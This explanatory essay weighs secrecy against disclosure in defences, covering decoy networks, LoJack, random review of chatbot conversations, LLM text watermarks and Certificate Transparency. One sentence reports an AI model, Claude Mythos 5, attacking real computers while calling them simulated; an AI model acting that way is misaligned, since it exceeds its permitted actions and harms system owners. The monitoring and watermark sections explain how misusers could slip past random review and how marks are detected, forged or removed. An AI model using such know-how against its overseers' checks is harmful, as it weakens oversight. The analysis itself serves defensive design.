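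The Tularosa study tested this with red-teamers, people whose job is to attack computer systems with the owner's permission. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues (2019) describe the design in *The Tularosa Study* and report 132 participants. The 2021 analysis reports 139 and uses data from 123, excluding two sessions with data or timing problems and one person who didn't meet the criteria.

Each participant worked alone for a day on a separate copy of a simulated company network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux computers. Participants played a spy who had already got into the network and had to collect as much useful information as possible. For 60 of the 123 participants, the network also contained 50 decoys. The decoys answered scans almost exactly as real computers did, but every attempt to break into one failed. The researchers told some participants with decoys and some without that there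 might be deception on the network, which made four groups.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Average number of successful attacks they reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Average number of detected EternalBlue attacks on real computers | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants who copied valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

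EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows, and the researchers had deliberately left several computers open to it.

The decoys hindered the participants. People who faced them sent about a quarter less data to real computers than people who did not, and 35 per cent of their network packets went to decoys. Every one of them also set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real computer. This is unsurprising, because anyone who scans the whole network touches the decoys too. The alerts would still give a defender an early alarm if somebody was watching for them, but the experiment had no human defenders.

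### Did the warning help the intruders?

The participants who faced decoys after a warning did slightly or considerably worse on every row of the table than those who faced them without one, the opposite of what we would expect if secrecy were essential. They also aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys (3.4 on average, compared with 1.7) and set off the first alert after about 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception, and one participant admitted wasting a lot of time on this.

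Other results are harder to interpret. Only 11 of the 30 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 who had no warning. The researchers think the warned group made less progress, and note that its members kept setting off alerts all day. But some of them may have grown wary of suspicious machines, in which case the warning helped them a little. Participants who faced decoys without a warning also made 3,015 failed EternalBlue attempts, nearly three times as many as any other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but people who don't suspect a decoy may blame their tools and try again, so not warning intruders can also waste their time.

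The evidence that a warning strengthens decoys is therefore suggestive at best. Four unwarned participants and two warned ones copied valuable files, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. The 2021 paper leaves out comparisons that were not significant, so readers can't see how many the researchers tried. It also contains errors, such as giving a p-value of 0.0034 for a difference in the use of a stolen administrator account when the test statistic corresponds to about 0.034. It seems fairly safe to say that a vague warning did not ruin the decoys.

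Part of the reason may be that leaving participants unwarned did not hide the decoys very well. Participants said whether they believed there was deception on the network, and two raters scored their answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report an average of 3.60 for people with decoys and 2.19 for people without. The warning made a smaller difference (3.21 with it, 2.58 without), which could have been due to chance.

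Participants who suspected deception generally could not locate it. Only one correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real computers for fakes. A warned participant whose network had no decoys wrote that it was "filled with deception" and that they had spent most of the day on false trails. Overall, though, a warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect. The researchers suspect this is because their simulated network was too tidy, with fewer of the careless users and faulty settings that intruders on real networks can mistake for traps.

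The participants had only a day, risked no punishment and faced simple decoys. More than half of them said their usual assignments last a week or longer, which would give them more time to work out which machines were fake. More elaborate decoys, which let an intruder think he has broken in, might fool him for longer. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues tested another technique, in which a computer gives false answers to an intruder's commands. It stopped participants from completing a specific data theft and made them more confused, but none of them had been warned about the deception.

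Neither experiment tested AI agents, so the results may not apply to them. Decoys may delay an agent less than a person, because an agent doesn't get tired or frustrated and can easily repeat a failed attack thousands of times. The alarm should be less affected, because an agent that connects to a decoy sets it off just as a person does. Warning an agent about decoys might also make it more willing to attack real computers, by giving it another reason to believe they are fake. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking real computers while it described its surroundings as simulated. Researchers could test these possibilities by repeating the experiment with agents in all four groups.

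### A secret choice and a secret design

A network's owner can reveal that half the machines are decoys, as long as intruders don't know which ones. Suppose an intruder knows that 50 of 100 computers are decoys and picks five at random to attack. His chance of avoiding every decoy is about 3 per cent, but a list of the decoys would raise it to 100 per cent.

The list of decoys is a secret choice from a set that everybody may know. An intruder who discovers one decoy still has 49 to avoid, and the owner can move them all to new addresses overnight. The list therefore serves as the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. The way the decoys work, by contrast, is a secret design. If every decoy answers a scan with the same odd delay, an intruder who notices the delay can find all 50, even after the owner moves them.

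A secret choice is safe only if nothing about the design gives it away. The decoys in the Tularosa study had an obvious flaw, because attacks on them never worked, but attacks on real computers often fail too. Suppose half of them do, for ordinary reasons. An intruder who first thought a machine had a 50 per cent chance of being a decoy should raise that to 67 per cent after one failure and 89 per cent after three independent failures, but by then he has set off the alarm. He would learn much more from knowing the make of the decoys and how the owner had configured them. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect decoys to be less effective when intruders know such details, even though they favour telling intruders that deception is possible.

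### LoJack: a tracker that thieves can't see

LoJack is a radio transmitter about the size of a pack of cards, which an installer hides in one of many possible places in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that the police recover 95 per cent of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with about 60 per cent of all stolen cars. Nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has LoJack, so buying LoJack doesn't make a thief less likely to choose the buyer's car.

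LoJack may still reduce theft in general. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) compares changes in car theft where LoJack was available with changes where it wasn't. This was possible because LoJack became available in different parts of the United States at different times. It reached Massachusetts in 1986, South Florida in 1988 and three more markets in 1990, and was in 12 markets by the end of 1994.

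They estimated that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) summarises their results as a 10 to 50 per cent fall in thefts in places where only 1.5 to 2 per cent of cars carried the device. The two estimates are compatible. In a city with 500,000 cars, 2 per cent coverage means 10,000 devices and about 3,300 fewer thefts a year. If thieves had been taking 10,000 cars a year, thefts would fall by a third.

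There is reason to doubt that so few devices had such a large effect. The company chose where to sell LoJack, and it probably preferred places with a lot of car theft, where the rate might have come down anyway. Ayres and Levitt found that other crimes hardly changed, which makes better policing or a stronger economy an unlikely explanation. That finding doesn't rule out causes that affect only cars, such as better locks. NBER also mentions that theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles after LoJack arrived, but these figures include the effects of everything else that happened in those years.

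A simple model shows how a few hidden trackers could protect every car. In the version Gonzalez-Navarro uses, a thief steals a car only if

B(1 − P) − JP ≥ C

where B is what he gets for the car, P is the chance that he fails, J is what going to jail costs him and C is the cost of carrying out the theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is $1,000, J is $20,000 and C is $300. A thief fails 2 per cent of the time with an ordinary car and 90 per cent of the time with a tracked one.

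| What the thief knows | P | Left side of the formula | Does he steal the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No car has a tracker | 2% | $580 | Yes |
| 2% of cars have one, and he can't tell which | 3.8% | $210 | No |
| He can see that this car has one | 90% | −$17,900 | No |
| He can see that this car doesn't have one | 2% | $580 | Yes |

A thief can avoid visible trackers by taking a car without one, so they protect only the cars that carry them. When trackers are hidden, every car is slightly risky to steal. With these numbers, that risk is enough to deter him from stealing any of them, although a shorter jail term or a more valuable car would change the result.

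Workshops that dismantle stolen cars for parts face a greater risk because they handle so many. If 2 per cent of stolen cars have a tracker and each tracker leads the police to the workshop, the chance that a workshop has been raided passes 50 per cent by the time it receives its 35th car and reaches 87 per cent by its hundredth. LoJack led to the break-up of 53 such workshops in Los Angeles alone, according to NBER.

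A LoJack mostly protects people other than its buyer. Ayres and Levitt estimate that one more LoJack benefits society by about fifteen times its cost, but that the owner and the insurer receive less than a tenth of that benefit. As a result, too few people buy one.

### When thieves know which cars have it

In Mexico, by contrast, Ford fitted LoJack free of charge to certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. The device was just as well hidden, but thieves knew which models to avoid.

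*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to compare each model's risk of theft before and after the programme began. The risk fell by 48 per cent for the protected cars, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thieves took about 22 more cars of the same models in states without the programme, so nearly a fifth of those thefts had moved elsewhere.

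This supports part of the argument for hiding the choice. Announcing which cars had LoJack protected their owners and shifted some of the risk to other people. Those owners would have gained much less from a hidden tracker. However, Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear rise in thefts of other models within the four states, possibly because many thieves were stealing to order for parts and had no use for a different model. The estimate of displacement also depends on the analysis, since the 2008 version of the study concluded that most of the prevented thefts reappeared in neighbouring states. Neither version replicates the American result, because Ford's programme worked differently.

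The 2008 version also reports that Ford paid for only the first year of the tracking service, and that only about 40 per cent of the cars still had it by the time they were three years old. The effect on theft nevertheless stayed roughly constant. Thieves knew the model but couldn't tell which owners had stopped paying, and a 40 per cent chance of a working tracker seems to have deterred them about as well as certainty did.

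An AI company faces a similar decision if it can afford to run an expensive monitor on only 2 per cent of its accounts. If it announces that it monitors new accounts, misusers will look for old ones. But if it selects accounts at random and publishes only the percentage, every misuser has to consider the risk of being monitored.

### The arithmetic of random review

Suppose the company's staff read 5 per cent of all conversations, selected independently and at random, and always recognise a violation when they read one. If a customer breaks the rules in *n* conversations, the chance that they catch him at least once is

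1 − 0.95^n

This is 51 per cent after 14 violations and 95 per cent after 59. Other rates give these results:

| Share of conversations reviewed | Chance of catching a single violation | Violations for an even chance of a catch | Violations for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 5% | 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 14 |

The company can publish the rate at which it reviews conversations, since a customer who knows it still can't tell which ones will go unreviewed. Publishing it may even help, because the reviews can only deter people who know about them.

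For random checks, the company only has to keep secret which conversations it will review. That is easy if it picks them after the conversations have ended, because until then there is nothing to steal. If it picks them in advance, anyone who can read the list, or the random seed that produced it, can see which conversations won't be reviewed. That might include an employee or an AI agent working on the company's own systems. Reviewing every twentieth conversation would be worse still, since anyone who learned the position of one reviewed conversation would know all the others.

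The calculation overstates the chance of catching a violation because it assumes reviewers recognise every one they read. If they recognise only 60 per cent and their mistakes are random, the effective rate falls from 5 to 3 per cent. The chance of catching at least one is then 35 per cent after 14 violations, 83 per cent after 59 and 95 per cent after 99. The company can make up for this by reading more.

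Reading more conversations doesn't help reviewers catch violations that they consistently fail to recognise. Suppose that they always recognise six kinds of violation in ten and never recognise the other four, perhaps because those involve chemistry that they don't understand. A customer who keeps repeating one kind, without knowing which ones they miss, has a 57 per cent chance of being caught after 59 violations. That chance never rises above 60 per cent, however many violations he commits or conversations they read. If he knows which kinds they miss, it is zero. These blind spots are part of the monitoring system's design, and publishing the rate of checks is safe only while the system would still work if customers knew its design.

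The draws may not be independent either. If the company selects 5 per cent of its customers each month and reads everything they write, a customer with 59 violations that month has a 5 per cent chance of being selected, not 95. The staff read as much as before and see the same number of violations on average, but the violations come from fewer customers. If the company samples conversations, a customer can also keep his chance at 5 per cent by putting all 59 violations into one long conversation. The company could sample single messages instead, but reviewers often need the rest of the conversation to understand a message.

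It could also spread the draws more evenly by picking one conversation at random from every block of 20. A customer who breaks the rules in all 20 is certain to have one of those conversations reviewed. This works only if customers can't tell when a review has happened. A customer who notices that the staff have read his third conversation in a block knows they won't review the remaining 17.

### One grave act

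Random review, like a hidden verdict, is a poor defence against someone who needs to break the rules only once. If reviewers check 5 per cent of actions, that one violation has a 95 per cent chance of going unreviewed, and there are no later violations for them to catch.

A heavier penalty could in theory make up for the low rate. If a violation is worth G to the customer and being caught costs him L, it pays him to try when

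0.95G > 0.05L

so the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain. The most that a company can usually do is close the account. If a replacement costs $100, this deters only violations worth less than about $5.26. Repeating the violation doesn't change the sum, because on average he gets away with 19 before the staff catch him and he loses the $100.

If each of those 19 violations does little harm, the company may be able to tolerate them, and random review lets it stop the customer before he commits hundreds. But if a single violation could kill people, the company also needs a classifier that checks every request and can block the answer.

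Random review can still measure how much the classifier misses. If staff read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations that it let through and find no violations, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contains a violation they would recognise. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would have to read about three million and find none.

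## Watermarks: a hidden signal that depends on a secret key

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets the company recognise the text after someone has pasted it into an essay or a news article. Like a random review, it can work even when everyone knows about it, and the company can publish the method as long as it keeps the key secret. Cryptographers have worked out when such a pattern is undetectable to anyone without the key, which is a stronger guarantee than the earlier cases could offer.

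### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes one of the simplest schemes. Before the model picks each token, the system uses the key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks arbitrary to anyone without the key, and it changes from token to token. In the strict version, the model never picks a red token. In the milder version, the system raises the scores of green tokens slightly, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would.

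The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If the text has T tokens, g of them are green and the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A writer who doesn't know the lists will use about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. If half the vocabulary is green, the expected count in 200 tokens is 100. If the detector finds 140, z is 40/√50, or about 5.7. Unmarked text would score that high roughly one time in 100 million.

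The watermark is hard to detect in short texts, because the detector has too little to count, and in predictable ones, because the model has too few choices. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't affect it. The table shows how much this matters if the model picks green 70 per cent of the time when it has a real choice and 50 per cent of the time otherwise.

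| Tokens in the text | z if every token is a real choice | z if one token in five is |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 28.3 | 5.7 |

The more predictable text has to be 25 times as long to give the same evidence. OpenAI saw the same effect when it tested its watermark, textGrain. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, the detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages and 95 per cent of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology, but in far fewer passages about mathematics.

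### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published a different scheme, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. It chooses each token through a tournament. The system draws 2^m candidates according to the model's own probabilities and compares them in pairs over *m* rounds, using a different key in each round. It uses the round's key, the last few tokens and the candidate itself to give each candidate a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and ties are broken at random.

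Suppose a tournament has one key and two equally likely words, "overcast" and "grey". If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "grey" wins only if the system draws it twice, so "overcast" has a 75 per cent chance of winning. When the preceding words are different, the key may give "grey" the 1 and "overcast" the 0, and on average each word still appears half the time. The detector looks up the 0 or 1 for every word in a text and takes the average. Unmarked text averages 0.5, while text made entirely of choices like this one averages 0.625.

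According to a press summary from Nature Asia, SynthID-Text has one mode that preserves the quality of the text and another that gives up a little quality for a stronger mark. Google tested it on about 20 million responses in live conversations with its Gemini chatbot. Some users received marked answers, and Anthropic reports that the difference between their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and those for unmarked answers was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that users didn't mind the watermark, but Google did not design the trial to show whether someone looking for the mark could find it.

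Google later released the code, as Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit* reported. Anthropic has put a version of SynthID-Text into every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026, when the EU began to require companies to mark AI-generated text. New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended it to four older models on 16 November, though only for developers who keep the default sampling settings. OpenAI announced its textGrain watermark on 5 October and is adding it to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU. Developers who use OpenAI's API can choose whether to turn it on. OpenAI had decided against a text watermark in 2024, after a survey in which almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it had one.

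Anthropic has publicly disclosed that the watermark exists and which published method it resembles. It keeps the key secret, along with some design details, such as how many preceding tokens the system uses.

### A mark that cannot be found

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) shows how to mark a model's text so that no efficient observer without the key can distinguish it from the model's ordinary text, whatever questions the observer asks. This disproves the common claim that a determined analyst will always find a hidden signal.

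Their definition takes the form of a game. An observer can send prompts to a model and study the replies. The model is either marked or unmarked, and he has to guess which. His advantage is

| P(he guesses "marked" when it is) − P(he guesses "marked" when it isn't) |

where the outer bars mean the size of the difference. The watermark is undetectable if this advantage is negligible for every observer with a realistic amount of computing power. "Negligible" means that it shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other power of 1/λ as the key length λ grows. The customer who looked for a hidden check by timing replies could make up for a small difference by collecting more of them. Here the difference is so small that no realistic number of replies would be enough.

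In this scheme, the model begins its reply without a watermark, choosing words at random as usual. Once the opening contains enough randomness, the system combines it with the key to compute the numbers that decide the remaining word choices. Someone with the key can recompute these numbers and check whether the words fit them. The numbers look random to everyone else, and asking the same question again produces new ones because the opening is different each time.

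If the opening contains as much randomness as 128 coin tosses, the chance that any two of a trillion replies share an opening is less than one in 600 trillion. SynthID-Text relies on only a few preceding tokens, which a customer can easily make recur. The same key favours the same words each time those tokens recur. In the example with "overcast" and "grey", the customer would need fewer than 20 replies in each of two contexts to notice that the key favours different words in each, provided nothing else about the contexts affects the choice.

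In both schemes a single marked answer looks like an ordinary one, so the difference is easy to miss. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) points out that every undetectable watermark leaves the model's overall mix of outputs unchanged, but that undetectability is a stronger guarantee because it must hold even when an observer asks as many questions as they like and adapts them to the answers. Several well-known watermarks, including the one with green and red lists, are detectable by this standard.

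Christ, Gunn and Zamir rely on the assumption, common to most of cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Their guarantee covers only what an observer can learn from the text of the replies. It wouldn't stop an employee from revealing the mark or a thief from copying the key. An observer who could submit text to the detector would find out at once that the replies are marked. A careless implementation might also slow the model down enough for an observer to measure.

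The mark needs randomness, which limits its usefulness. Replies that are too short or predictable remain unmarked, so the observer learns nothing from them, but the company can't recognise them either.

Shannon considered hiding a message's existence a psychological problem and set it aside. Cryptographers have since proved that a watermark can be hidden from anyone without the secret key, but this doesn't show that the watermarks companies use are equally well hidden.

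### Looking for the mark in Claude

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents statistical tests for three families of watermark. The tests detected watermarks in models that the researchers had marked themselves, including some marked with SynthID-Text. The tests found no watermarks in three commercial models, but none of the companies had said its model was marked, so nobody could tell whether the tests had missed any.

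Claude offered a better test because Anthropic had said which models carried the watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried to detect it using only prompts and replies. Desyatirikov had the model complete a sentence with one of four words, such as the names of fruits, and varied the beginning of the sentence and the tokens just before the fruit. A watermark should make certain fruits more likely after certain tokens, however the sentence began. Ten versions of the test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although the test did detect SynthID-Text in a model running on Desyatirikov's own computer.

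He found one possible reason. SynthID-Text normally skips the mark when the same few tokens recur in a reply, and his test had the model copy its tokens from the prompt. When he changed his own model to count tokens in the prompt as earlier occurrences, the original test could no longer detect the mark. He doesn't claim to know whether Anthropic made the same choice.

He then had the model write the relevant tokens itself, as part of a long number. For each final digit of this number, he measured how often the model chose its favourite fruit, adjusting for differences between sentence beginnings. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest of these shares, where 1 means 100 percentage points.

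| Model | Month in 2026 | Marked, according to Anthropic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 0.57 |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 0.12 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 0.07 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 0.47 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 0.13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.48 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.39 |

The September result for Fable is weaker than it looks. The model refused 44 per cent of the requests, and it refused some numbers more often than others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had fixed beforehand. An unmarked model that he ran himself also produced a gap of 0.59, because it associated certain digits with certain fruits.

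Sonnet 5 provides the best evidence. Its gap on identical prompts grew from 0.12 to 0.47 after Anthropic listed it as marked. There were no refusals, and the digits affected its choices much as they affected Fable's. An ordinary preference for certain digits wouldn't explain the change unless Anthropic had also altered the model in some other way.

Haiku 4.5 puzzled Desyatirikov because it showed almost no change although Anthropic listed it as marked. He may have tested the model before it was marked. He repeated his test on 8 November, and New University reports that Anthropic extended the mark to Haiku 4.5 on 16 November. However, he says that Anthropic's support page already listed the model as marked on 8 November.

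Outsiders can therefore probably detect Claude's watermark with several thousand short requests to each model. The undisclosed details made this harder and may explain why the first ten versions failed, but they delayed a single researcher only briefly. However, the clearest result depended on a comparison from before and after Anthropic added the watermark, which an analyst usually can't make. Nobody without access to Anthropic's detector can confirm that Desyatirikov found the watermark.

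### Learning enough to forge it

The survey *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that some schemes are vulnerable to "watermark stealing", in which an attacker learns enough from a model's outputs to remove the mark or put it on other text. The attacker doesn't need the key itself, only a rough idea of which words it favours, which he can get by collecting marked text as an ordinary customer. A rough copy can also be enough to attack a classifier.

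A forged mark may do more harm than a missing one. It could make a student's own essay look like Claude's work, or make a company appear responsible for an abusive message. A company that fears forgery can issue a new key, but this is less convenient than changing a password because texts with the old mark remain in circulation, and the detector has to keep checking for old keys.

If the company changed its key every month for two years and tested each text against all 24 keys at a 1 per cent false-positive rate per key, an unmarked text would have about a 21 per cent chance of being flagged. To bring the total back to about 1 per cent, the company would have to raise the z-score threshold for each key from about 2.3 to 3.3. In the green-list example, with a real choice at every token, a watermarked text would then need to be about twice as long to have an even chance of detection.

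### Removal is a separate question

Even an undetectable mark can be easy to destroy. Someone who wants to pass off a chatbot's text as his own doesn't need to know whether it is marked, because he can rewrite it as a precaution. If he does know that it is marked, he may still not know how much he has to change to remove the mark.

A watermark can survive some editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, in which an adversary changes 200 in the most damaging way possible. Each change can make both the changed token and the next one non-green, because the next token's green list depends on the changed token. That still leaves 600 green tokens, which gives a z-score of about 6.3.

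Real marks are weaker because the model can't always choose a green word. OpenAI tested textGrain on 400-token English passages, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The detector found the mark in about 92 per cent of unedited passages. Replacing a tenth of the words reduced this to 66 per cent, and replacing a quarter to 17 per cent. Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove Claude's mark completely, but replacing every word will.

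*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) argues that no scheme can solve this problem entirely. A detector has to leave most good answers to a question unflagged, or it would flag answers that people wrote themselves. An adversary who can recognise a good answer and move from one good answer to another will therefore eventually reach one that the detector doesn't flag. The argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works, so keeping the method or the key secret doesn't prevent the attack.

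The proof shows that removal is possible, but the paper describes its general attack as not very efficient. It also suggests, without proof, that better AI will help attackers more than defenders, because judging a text seems to be easier than writing one. Weaker watermarks can still be useful against people who make little effort to remove them, or for keeping AI-generated text out of training data.

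The impossibility argument does not contradict the theorem of Christ, Gunn and Zamir. They prove that an observer can't tell whether a text is marked, while the impossibility argument is about an attacker who changes the text whether or not it is marked. Undetectability can still make removal harder, because an attacker who can't see the mark doesn't know when they have rewritten enough, unless they can use the detector to check.

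### Who should have the detector?

A public detector would let teachers, editors and people accused of using AI check a text for themselves. But it would let adversaries keep changing a text until the detector no longer found the mark, or until it accepted a forged one. Denying adversaries this feedback makes both attacks harder, as it does with attacks on a chatbot's safeguards.

EU rules treat text differently from other media. The European Commission says the duty to mark AI-generated content is binding, while the Code of Practice that explains how to comply is voluntary. Companies whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to comply. The law firm Freshfields notes that the code requires watermarks in text only if it is free-form and longer than 200 tokens. Under the code, companies should also offer a detection tool, generally free of charge. But another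 law firm, PLMJ, says the code lets only specialists use less reliable methods, such as detecting watermarks in free-form text.

Companies followed this division in the autumn of 2026:

| Company | Who can check text | Who can check other media |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approved organisations, such as regulators, the media and researchers | Anyone, for supported files with a signed label |
| OpenAI | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Anyone, for images and audio |
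| Google | Its public website does not cover text | Anyone, for images, video and audio |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company plans to give more people access to its text detector. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's answers could soon contain invisible watermarks*, OpenAI gives a different reason for restricting its own detector, citing missed watermarks and false positives rather than attackers.

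OpenAI worries about mistakes, and its figures show why. If a university tests 10,000 essays of about 400 tokens, and 1,000 of them carry OpenAI's watermark, the detector should flag about 920 of the marked essays and 90 of the unmarked ones. If students have edited the marked essays as heavily as in OpenAI's second test, the detector should flag only about 170 of them and the same 90 unmarked essays, so about a third of the flagged essays would be unmarked. Even a correct flag doesn't prove that a student cheated, since the chatbot may only have translated the student's own work.

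These mistakes are also a reason to give more people access to the detector. Simon Cole, a criminologist who studies forensic science, told New University that someone who can't use the detector can't repeat the test that led to an accusation. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) adds that users who can't check a company's claims will reasonably assume the worst. Many people believed that Claude's watermark would spoil its code, for example, and had only Anthropic's word that it wouldn't. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) suggests that companies should have their watermarks certified before release, recalibrate the detector afterwards and sign each report it produces.

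A company may also be able to publish part of its detector. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) proposes marking text with two keys. The company publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other key secret. A forger can practise against the public detector, but the company's private test for both keys catches most of the forgeries that pass the public one. In the experiments, the public detector also gave people little extra help in removing the mark. The researchers tested only their own watermarks on open models, so companies don't yet know how well the design would withstand customers with time and money.

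*DHMark* (2026) makes a related distinction between detecting a mark and verifying who put it there. If anyone can use the public rule for recognising a mark to create one, a positive result no longer shows that the text came from the company. The paper also mentions PVMark, a method in which a company keeps its detection key secret but publishes a mathematical proof that it ran the detector correctly. The proof could reassure an accused student that the result wasn't made up, but he would still need independent tests to know how often the detector is wrong about essays like his.

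## Public logs: Certificate Transparency and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

If only the company can use its watermark detector or read its monitoring log, outsiders have to take its word for what they show. Some operators have made their logs more trustworthy by publishing them. Certificate Transparency publishes logs of the certificates that identify websites, and Apple has applied the same idea to the servers that run its AI models.

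A log may need three kinds of protection. Confidentiality means outsiders can't read it, integrity means nobody can change or delete an entry without others noticing, and completeness means the log contains everything it should. If a chatbot company keeps a secret log of the conversations its classifier flags, the secrecy protects customers' privacy, but an employee with the right access could still delete the entry about his own account or switch off recording for an hour. Secrecy makes both harder to notice because fewer people look at the log.

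### False certificates

When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank's web address. Organisations called certification authorities sign these statements. Browsers trust many authorities, and each can technically issue a certificate for any website, so a single careless or compromised authority can put the users of any site at risk.

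In 2011 hackers broke into a Dutch certificate authority, DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the break-in led engineers to develop Certificate Transparency. Several independent organisations, including Cloudflare, now run public logs of certificates. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, and many browsers reject certificates without timestamps from at least two logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

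The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they make it hard to use one against browsers without leaving public evidence. Anyone can also read the names on every logged certificate, including names that a company uses only for internal tests.

### Proving that nobody rewrote the log

A cryptographic hash function protects the integrity of the logs by turning any file into a short code, here 32 bytes long. Unlike NeuralHash, which was meant to give similar pictures the same code, a cryptographic hash function produces a completely different code if even one letter changes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

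The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. The operator signs the root and publishes it. For a log with eight entries, the last steps are

h1234 = H(h12, h34)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

where H is the hash function, h12 is the hash that covers entries 1 and 2, and so on. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies h4, h12 and h5678. The person checking hashes entry 3 himself and combines the result with h4 to get h34. He combines that with h12 to get h1234, and finally with h5678. If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log.

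Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, since 2^30 is roughly 1.07 billion, so the proof needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A list of every entry's hash would take up 32 gigabytes.

A similar proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root was h1234, so the operator only has to supply h5678. Anyone who kept yesterday's root can combine it with h5678 and compare the result with today's root. If the operator had changed entry 2 overnight, the two would not match.

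*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a specification from the internet standards body IETF, lets anyone who has a signed timestamp later demand an inclusion proof. If the log can't provide one, that is evidence it isn't working correctly. A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. Each version would pass its own checks, so people have to compare the roots they receive. One proposed redesign has outside parties check and co-sign the roots.

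### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Public evidence helps only if somebody looks at it. Millions of devices look up website addresses through Cloudflare's service at the internet address 1.1.1.1. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina put all of them in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until outsiders reported them in September 2025.

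Fina had revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour. The other seven remained valid for between nine and 102 days. One that Fina issued in September 2024 stayed valid for six weeks without the supposed victim noticing. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted to a public mailing list, pointed out that three more were still valid on 3 September 2025. The logs did eventually expose the certificates, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

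Cloudflare was unusually well placed to find the certificates, since it runs a service that warns customers about certificates for their domains. It lists three mistakes of its own: the service didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, Cloudflare hadn't filtered the large number of alerts about its own names, and it therefore hadn't turned alerts on for all of them. Its staff also misjudged two reports from its bug-reporting programme. They responded within 34 minutes to a post they saw on the mailing list, and Microsoft blocked the certificates the same day.

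Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. Fina said it had issued them for internal tests and destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare couldn't verify this. An attacker would also have had to intercept the connection of a victim whose software trusted Fina. Windows trusted Fina by default, but Apple's, Google's and Mozilla's software didn't.

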